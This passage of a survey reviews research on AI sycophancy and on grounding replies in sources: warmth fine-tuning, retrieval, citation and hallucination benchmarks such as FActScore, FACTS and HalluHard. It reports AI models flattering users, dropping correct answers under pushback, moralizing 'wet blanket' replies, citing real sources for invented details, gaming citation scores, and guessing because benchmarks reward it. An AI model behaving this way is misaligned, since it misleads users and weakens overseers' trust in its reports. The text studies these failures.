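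Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the approving agent more and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". A developer who judged usefulness by return visits would have picked the agent that made people less willing to apologize. The BlenderBot signals that rewarded replies for keeping the user talking have the same weakness.

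The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Part of the difference may therefore come from the second version talking people into feeling guilty. The researchers also did not check whether participants were in the right, and some may have been. The use of "dependence" in the title is based on what people said they would do after one conversation, not on what they did over the following months.

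### Warmth, tact and personal taste

Warm and machine-like replies swayed participants about equally in the first of these experiments. But training a model to sound warm can change the content of its replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

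The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) found that warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. Most models will reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, for example, but the paper notes that a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

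Fine-tuning in general does not seem to have caused the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the models' error rates stayed about the same or fell. Four of the five warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

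Warmth can still be useful. People may stop reading an accurate answer that sounds contemptuous, and a beginner who shows someone a first poem may need encouragement to write a second. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though no one yet knows whether this would preserve both qualities. Models trained on their rewritten replies became less accurate even though the rewrites were meant to keep the facts intact, so developers would need to measure accuracy directly.

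Users also want different things. A lawyer checking a brief may want every flaw listed, while someone who has just lost a job may want a gentler start. OpenAI noted that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". But when an agent adapts to a person, it may change the facts it states as well as its tone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, with and without a short profile of the invented user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

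Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14% from users who seemed open to it. They corrected the first group less often, whereas tact would mean correcting them in gentler words.

### Correction or capitulation?

Never changing an answer when challenged is no better than always changing it. A user's challenge is evidence, and its strength depends on the user. Suppose an agent's answers are right 60% of the time. If users dispute right and wrong answers equally often, a challenge carries no information and the agent should keep its answer. If they dispute wrong answers four times as often, the chance that a disputed answer is right falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 4), or 27%. The agent should then doubt its answer, even if it has no better one.

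Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested which messages make a model change its mind. The models were open ones with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the questions had short factual answers, so the results may not hold for the largest current agents. Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly. It then received one of several follow-up messages:

| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
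| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Disputes the answer without giving another | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

Disputing the model's answer without offering another cut its accuracy in half. Supplying an answer moved the model towards it, whether it was right or wrong. None of the 81 answers that had stayed wrong when the question was repeated became right in a new chat. A user who already knows the answer can correct this model, but one who only suspects a mistake will probably make the answer worse by disputing it.

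Some models are better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, switched to the correct answer on 50 of the 200 questions when the user disputed its reply and supplied that answer. When the user supplied a wrong answer instead, it gave up only 8 correct answers.

A fair test needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong. If every test user is mistaken, an agent can get a perfect score by contradicting everyone. None of the 3,298 messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used contains a claim labelled as valid, and their main measure does not penalize needless disagreement. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, were slightly more common.

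## Tying replies to sources: retrieval, search and citation

When a user disputed an answer in Tran's experiments, the model could only answer from memory again. An agent that can search has the better option of looking up the answer and showing the user where it came from.

### Why memory is not enough

Training data can't teach a model about events that happened after the data was collected. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked five commercial models which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. As far as the researchers knew, the models' training data ended months earlier, so no model could have learned the answer from it.

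Models are less reliable on rare facts, even old ones, because few training documents mention them. Developers cannot easily fill these gaps by fine-tuning, which Gekhman and colleagues found can make a model less accurate.

When a model answers from memory, the reader has no source to check the answer against, even if it is correct. As Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, users must either accept the claim blindly or verify it themselves.

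In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant passages and adds them to the model's context before it writes. Operators can update the documents without retraining the model, and users can read them.

### Answering "How old was he then?"

Suppose a user asks who first walked on the Moon, and the agent replies that Neil Armstrong did, on 20 July 1969. The user's next message is "How old was he then?"

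The agent first has to decide whether to search. In many current systems, the model does this by writing either a search command or the start of an answer. Searching takes time and money, and the model may well give Armstrong's age correctly without it, but it needs a search to give a source.

Next, the agent needs a query that makes sense on its own, since "How old was he then?" would match pages about almost anyone. A language model reads the conversation and rewrites the message as "How old was Neil Armstrong when he walked on the Moon on 20 July 1969?" The name and date come from the agent's reply, so a rewriter that read only the user's messages would miss them. Users often spread a request over several messages. In a sample of 8,133 real conversations, the user's last message contained only about a third of the content words the user had typed, according to *The Prompt Is Not the Query*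 (2026).

The query then goes to a retriever, which searches documents that software has already cut into passages. For MTRAG, a benchmark of multi-turn RAG conversations, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) used passages of 512 tokens with an overlap of 100, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next. Keyword retrievers score passages by the words they share with the query. Dense retrievers turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and favour passages whose embeddings match the query's. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, give the usual formula:

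P(passage | query) ∝ exp(e(passage) · e(query))

Here e(passage) and e(query) are the embeddings, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If a biography of Armstrong scores 5 and a page about his spacesuit scores 3, the formula makes the biography exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the spacesuit page to be the right passage. A slower model can then compare the best candidates with the query and reorder them. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) uses a language model for this step.

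The agent then adds the top passages to the context, and the model writes its reply. Suppose one passage gives Armstrong's date of birth, 5 August 1930, and another gives the date of the Moon walk, 20 July 1969. Subtracting the years gives 39, but his birthday was still 16 days away, so he was 38. Finally, the agent cites both passages, because neither gives his age on its own.

### From fetched passages to research agents

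The simplest design retrieves once for each message and pastes the results into the context. Nakano and colleagues describe two ways to train the retriever. In dense passage retrieval, people mark the relevant passages for each training question, and the retriever learns to score those passages above others. The original RAG system trained the retriever and the answering model together, so the retriever learned to favour passages that made the correct answer more probable.

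A single round of retrieval can miss information needed for the answer. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a text-only browser, could search repeatedly. At each step, it received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its progress, then wrote one command, for example to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. When it stopped browsing, it answered the question from the quotations it had saved.

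Pre-trained models can't use the browser's commands without training, so OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser. It also collected 21,500 comparisons between answers and trained a reward model on most of them. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

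DeepMind's GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from Menick and colleagues, used a simpler search method. It sent the user's question to Google unchanged and read long extracts from the results. LaMDA, from the same period, cited sources with links, but GopherCite followed each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Software restricted the quotation to text that appeared in the retrieved page, so the model could not misquote.

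To train GopherCite, the team prompted the original model to write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The team fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 good examples, then used raters' preferences for reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle several times. Raters found 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported. When the model declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, the figure rose to 90% of the remaining answers.

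Later agents learned to search with less human guidance. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let a model alternate between reasoning, searching and reading results until it answered or reached a limit. They rewarded it only when its final answer matched the correct one. They also masked the search results because the model had not written them, as is done with such text in instruction tuning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved performance by 41% over several RAG methods.

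Checking for an exact match can grade a short answer such as a date, but not a long report. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write long reports with citations. The agent can search the web and scientific papers, and open full pages. They first trained it to imitate 16,000 examples of GPT-5 searching and answering, then used reinforcement learning with rubrics and extra rewards for good citations. During training, another model compared several of the agent's attempts and the pages they had found, then wrote new rubric criteria. Some of these penalized tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score.

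| System | Average score on four report-writing benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model, with the same search tools | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 |

The last two scores are too close to rank the systems, especially because some of OpenAI's results come from samples of 100 questions. On one benchmark, however, a question cost about $0.002 with DR Tulu and $1.80 with OpenAI's system.

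### Where each step fails

An agent may fail to search when it should. Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave five models 200 questions about news from November 2025 and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of the 191 news questions with valid results. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly, so the problem was in deciding when to search. For 90 of the remaining news questions, it replied that it lacked enough information instead of searching.

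Even the two better models relied partly on a question's wording to decide whether to search. A score that subtracts missed searches from successful ones was about 0.84 for questions with a cue such as "recent" or a year, and about 0.57 for those without one. The study ran each question only once, and because of a setup error, GPT-5 mini never received an instruction that discouraged the other models from searching. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these failures occur than it is for any ranking of the products.

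*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) finds that training agents with rewards only for correct final answers sometimes leads them to skip the search and answer from memory. Searching too much can also cause problems. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search made models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to say that a question had no answer.

When the agent does search, its query may be about the wrong subject. If the user had asked about Buzz Aldrin before typing "How old was he then?", a query rewriter that still took "he" to mean Armstrong would lead the agent to give a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. Katsis and colleagues found that, even with rewritten queries, a retriever's top five results included 89% of the relevant passages for the first question in a conversation and 47% for later ones.

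Sending the whole conversation as the query does not reliably improve retrieval. Katsis and colleagues found it did worse than sending the last message alone, because the retriever kept returning the same passages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found the opposite for most retrievers when they split 750 complex questions into clues and revealed one per turn. Compared with asking the full question at once, answer quality fell by 11.7% when the query contained all the user's messages and by 16.3% when it contained only the latest. The two results are compatible because Handa and Azad's clues all belonged to one question, while the MTRAG conversations moved on to new questions, so old messages mostly added noise.

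Retrieval can also return irrelevant passages along with the relevant ones. When GPT-4o received only the relevant passages in MTRAG, model judges gave its replies 0.73 out of 1. The score fell to 0.68 when irrelevant passages were added, and to 0.66 when GPT-4o used the retriever's own results. Sources can also conflict. Menick and colleagues warn that a reply may cite one convincing study when several others failed to replicate it, and a reader who sees only the quotation cannot know about the failed replications.

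A model can contradict a correct source it has retrieved, because what it learned in training still influences the probability of every token, along with the retrieved text. If thousands of training documents name a company's former chief executive, the model may write that name even though the page in its context gives the new one. The MTRAG results give some indication of how often replies stray from their sources. Human raters gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the passages, compared with 3.8 for replies that people had corrected. These scores don't show whether unfaithful content came from training data or was made up.

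The hardest failure to notice is when a system cites a real source for an invented detail. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists and is about SimpleQA, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Checking that the link works would not reveal the error. Such errors help explain why, even with web search, about 30% of the claims from the best system tested were hallucinations.

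### Hard questions in MTRAG-UN

In February 2026 researchers at IBM released a harder companion to MTRAG. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, concentrate on four situations:

- The documents do not contain the answer.
- The question is underspecified, so the agent cannot tell what the user means.
- The question makes sense only with earlier turns.
- The user did not understand the agent's last reply, or disagrees with it.

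People wrote the conversations by chatting with a working RAG system and correcting the passages it found and the replies it wrote. The team took one question and everything before it from each of 666 conversations, about four turns on average. The documents cover six areas, including government, banking and telecoms.

People also wrote the underspecified questions, but the team attached some of them to the end of existing conversations. Most of these continued the topic, and the others changed it abruptly. If a question has two or three possible meanings, a good reply briefly describes each one. If it has four to eight, the reply lists them by name, and if it has more, the reply asks an open question. For example, when a user asks about an unnamed American fast food chain, the reference reply names four chains and asks which one the user means.

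The table shows the share of relevant passages that each retriever placed in its top five results:

| Retriever | Last message only | Rewritten query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 (keywords) | 29% | 36% |
| BGE-base 1.5 (dense) | 25% | 38% |
| Granite R2 (dense) | 29% | 40% |
| Elser (learned word weights) | 40% | 49% |

Rewriting raised Elser's result from 39% to 52% for questions that depended on earlier turns, and from 40% to 46% for questions that made sense alone. But even the best combination missed half of the relevant passages. Elser may also have an advantage because the people who wrote the conversations used it to find passages.

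OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the best replies of 13 open models, scoring 0.76 with the correct passages and 0.65 with retrieved ones. The others scored between 0.50 and 0.68 even with the correct passages. Some models, including gpt-oss-120b, had become much better at replying that they had no answer. All 13 did poorly on underspecified questions because they tended to pick one plausible meaning and answer that.

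A 2026 competition on the same kinds of question had similar results. The system described in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) won the part on writing replies from supplied passages. It had seven models answer and a judge pick the reply most faithful to the passages. It scored 0.79 on answerable questions but 0.37 on underspecified ones. The judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification, because a reply can be faithful to a passage even when the passage is about the wrong thing.

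Bondarenko and colleagues also found a flaw in the test. Every unanswerable question came without passages, so their software replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing. A deployed retriever nearly always returns something, which makes it much harder to decide whether a question can be answered. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, who won the retrieval part, rewrote each question in five ways and merged the results (*AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, 2026). They concluded that judging whether a question was answerable limited their complete system more than finding passages did.

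### What a citation guarantees

Citations make claims easier to check. A reader can compare a claim with a short quotation in seconds, but may need minutes to find the evidence in a long linked page. Citations also help in training. Nakano and colleagues argue that raters judge more accurately and consistently when asked whether a source supports a claim than when asked whether the claim is true.

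But an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative. Part of the problem was that GopherCite had to quote a source, and few pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings. For the same reason, GopherCite would have difficulty supporting the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would require a list of every president's occupations.

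A citation also doesn't show that the agent weighed the evidence fairly. Rewarding an agent for references that raters find convincing encourages it to pick such references even when they don't reflect the evidence as a whole. WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true and cited an unreliable source.

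Readers often trust citations more than they should. In a randomized experiment with a representative US sample, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when they were wrong or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random, and found that even random citations raised trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

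## Measuring whether replies are supported by their sources

Even random citations raise readers' trust, so developers cannot count on users to notice bad ones. They have to test their agents, and to do that they must first decide what "supported" means. Suppose a museum closes at five, and many pages in an agent's training data give that time, but the museum's website lists six by mistake. If the agent reads the website and answers "six", its answer is in the source but is false and contradicts what the model learned in training. If it answers "five" and cites the website, its answer is true and matches its training but is not in the source.

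There are therefore three separate questions: whether the claim is in the source, whether the source is right, and whether the claim matches what the model learned in training. Outsiders have the most trouble answering the third, because they rarely see the training data. *HalluLens* (2025) looks for departures from the training data by using Wikipedia as a stand-in. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a claim from some other page, so a mismatch with Wikipedia is weak evidence that the claim departs from the training data.

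The meaning of "hallucination" depends on the question being studied. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, also counts a claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it. The agent that answered "five" and cited the website would be hallucinating by HalluHard's definition but not by Kalai and colleagues'.

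### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a protocol for people to judge whether a claim is in its source. In the paper's main example, a user learns that George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968, and asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25.

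Raters can't check the reply "he was 25 years old" without context, so they first work out its full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The reply is attributable to a source P if a typical reader would agree with "According to P, s", where s is the full statement. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date supports the reply, because the reader can calculate his age from the two dates.

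Raters work in two stages:

1. They see the conversation and the reply without the source, and judge whether they can understand everything in the reply.
2. If they can, they see the source and judge whether it supports all of the reply.

Rashkin and colleagues hid the source from raters in the first stage because raters who could see it would work out whom an unclear "he" referred to and not notice that the reply was unclear. In the second stage, raters see the source and fail the whole reply if its wording is misleading or even one detail is slightly altered.

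To test the protocol, nine trained raters judged 200 replies from each of several small models. When a fine-tuned model had the source document, raters could understand 99% of its replies, and 88% of those were attributable. For a model of the same size without the document, the figures were 58% and 25%, so about 15% of its replies passed both stages. Pairs of raters agreed on attribution 89% of the time, and raters agreed with experts 78% of the time.

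In another dataset, people chatted about topics from Wikipedia, and only 16% of their replies were attributable to the sentence supplied as the source. For a model trained to stay close to that sentence, the figure was 92%. People probably added opinions and things they already knew, which makes for good conversation but teaches a model that imitates them to say things its sources don't support.

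AIS deliberately leaves the quality of the source to other measures. An agent that repeated the museum's misprint would pass.

### Checking one claim at a time

Under AIS, one wrong date fails a biography of any length. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a reply into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculate:

FActScore = facts supported by the chosen source / all facts in the reply

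A model's score is the average over all the prompts it answers. Suppose a model writes three sentences about Mary I of England, and the chosen source is Wikipedia:

| Sentence | Atomic fact | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mary was Queen of England | Yes |
| 1 | Mary was Queen of Ireland | Yes |
| 1 | Her reign began in July 1553 | Yes |
| 2 | Her father was Henry VIII | Yes |
| 2 | Her mother was Catherine of Aragon | Yes |
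| 2 | Catherine was Henry's first wife | Yes |
| 3 | Edward VI was Mary's half-brother | Yes |
| 3 | Edward became king in 1549 | No, in 1547 |

The FActScore is 7/8, or 87.5%. Counting whole sentences in the same reply would give 67%, and AIS would give zero. A percentage of "supported" content therefore means little unless the reader knows which unit was scored.

The method gives all facts equal weight, so getting a date wrong counts as much as naming the wrong person as someone's mother. It also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these mostly meet both conditions, though they found one Wikipedia page that contradicted itself about whether a director had won one award or several for the same film.

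In 2023, human raters checked whether the facts in AI-written biographies of 183 people were supported. The share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's share fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Facts near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the start. Perplexity's citations did not indicate whether a sentence was accurate, since 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported sentences had citations.

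Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. Their software retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a language model judges whether the fact is true. The best versions came within two points of the human scores. But the judge that was better on individual facts sometimes gave a less accurate overall score, because most of its mistakes raised the score. A weaker judge made mistakes in both directions, which cancelled out. An accurate average therefore doesn't show that the judgments of individual facts are reliable.

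In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search as the source of evidence. In their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), a language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, runs five searches, and checks whether the results support it. This comes closer to testing whether a claim is true, because the evidence can come from sources the agent didn't use.

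SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and it was right in 76 of 100 disagreements. It also cost less than a twentieth as much. If SAFE were right every time it agreed with the crowdworkers, its accuracy would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or 93%. The real figure must be lower, because both can make the same mistake. Wei and colleagues call this performance superhuman, but they compared SAFE with crowdworkers, not specialists.

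FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Min and colleagues give an example of their own about Mary I, an accurate biography that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. To reward completeness, Wei and colleagues choose a number K of supported facts that a good reply should contain. If a reply has S supported facts and N unsupported ones:

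precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K = 64, a reply with eight supported facts and no mistakes scores 22%, while one with 60 supported facts and ten mistakes scores 90%. According to *HalluLens*, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models Wei and colleagues tested, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95%, and its score fell to 66.4% when K was 178. No value of K suits every request, because some requests, such as one for a date, need only one fact.

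### Long replies about a supplied document

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can answer using only a document it has been given. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, about half of them kept private so that developers cannot train on them. Each prompt contains a document, an instruction to rely on it alone, and a request for something like a summary or an explanation. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000.

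An agent could do well on such a test by being vague. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the agent might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but the user still doesn't know why revenue fell. So a panel of language models first judges whether the reply addresses the request, and a reply that all of them reject counts as inaccurate. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The panel also judges whether the document supports every claim in the reply, and the final score is the average of the judges' results.

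Jacovi and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges because models rated their own replies about 3% higher on average. The choice of judge could change scores by more than that. On the public prompts, GPT-4o's replies scored 85.3% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 70.7% with GPT-4o as the judge.

The second version, from December 2025, kept the prompts but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report these scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

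| Model | Grounding score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro did worse here than its predecessor despite being much better at answering questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%), so better recall evidently does not make a model's replies more faithful to a document.

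The judges' mistakes limit what we can conclude from the scores. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 320 replies. The accuracy figures they report imply that people accepted 252 replies and rejected 68. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 good replies and passed 22 of the 68 bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 42 good replies and passed 35 bad ones. A judge that accepted every reply would have agreed with people more often than either model, but it would have found no errors.

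If the two judges made mistakes at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model whose replies were all grounded would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it looks. The scores are better for detecting large differences between models than for estimating how often a model makes claims its source document doesn't support.

### HalluHard: reading what the agent cites

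By 2025 some older tests had become too easy. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models could reduce hallucinations to about 1% on LongFact, the prompt set Wei and colleagues built for SAFE. The HalluHard benchmark, from February 2026, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user, reading each reply and asking a follow-up, for three turns in all. Except in programming, every message includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

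Checking those citations means reading the sources. SAFE sees only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote, or accept a claim because a snippet is ambiguous. HalluHard's judge works like this:

1. A model extracts claims from the reply along with the sources cited for them.
2. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough, and opens web pages and PDFs in full.
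3. Software selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The model decides whether the reference is real and correctly cited, and whether its content supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails.

To test this judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The judge's decisions matched theirs on 97% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while SAFE matched 81.8% of their content decisions. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge's lead over SAFE is about seven claims, and the comparison did not cover law or medicine.

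For programming, a model with web search reads the whole reply and looks for packages, imports or functions that do not exist. One is enough to fail the reply. In the other subjects, Fan and colleagues tested 100 of the opening questions and sampled up to five claims per reply. These are the hallucination rates, first without and then with web search, for the two models they tested both ways:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
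| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search helped most with research and medicine. It made no difference for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and Claude did slightly worse at programming with it. The average is odd because it combines the share of bad claims in three subjects with the share of bad replies in the fourth.

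Separating the two checks shows where the remaining errors are. These are the failure rates on research questions:

| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, the models usually cited real papers but often misreported their contents. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have seen little more than an abstract. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read, and researchers may not want sources chosen that way.

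These rates can count a true statement as a hallucination if its citation is slightly wrong. For legal claims, the judge is instructed to reject a citation with any wrong detail, such as the year, and any content that the source supports only in part. That standard is reasonable for a lawyer filing a brief, but someone who just wants to know the law may care less about such errors.

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in every subject except programming. One cause may be that a model rereads its earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first replies to research questions reappeared in later replies. Programming conversations tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

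Reasoning before answering helped some models, but more reasoning did not reliably help further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% with a medium amount and fell to 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed around 45% at every setting.

Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real paintings and papers and others about invented ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but tended to guess about the real ones. They may have learned just enough about the real items to attempt a guess.

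### Why a model might prefer to guess

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages such guesses. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument begins with pre-training. A language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly:

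rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in classifying statements

The exact version subtracts two terms that are usually small. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can't distinguish it from false ones and will sometimes state a false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Two of the researchers proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

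The theorem applies to models fitted closely to their training text. A finished agent need not hallucinate, since one that always answered "I don't know" never would. The speaker in a talk with the same title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, hosted by FAR.AI, states that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

Kalai and colleagues blame evaluation methods for the persistence of hallucinations. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so the model should always guess. A model that guesses randomly at 365 people's birthdays will get about one right and make about 364 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth, WildBench, may still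 score it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from answering is:

p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k), which is the break-even confidence. A penalty of 1 point puts it at 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points with a penalty of 1 and should answer. With a penalty of 3 it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should decline. To set the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, the penalty has to be t / (1 − t). (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

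Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to include the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect compared with all the tests that reward guessing. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

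Data from another part of the FACTS suite show how much the rule can matter. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues gave models 2,104 factual questions to answer from memory. The last two columns apply Kalai and colleagues' penalties to the results, counting every reply that was neither right nor a refusal as wrong:

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
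| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 54.2 | 9.8 |
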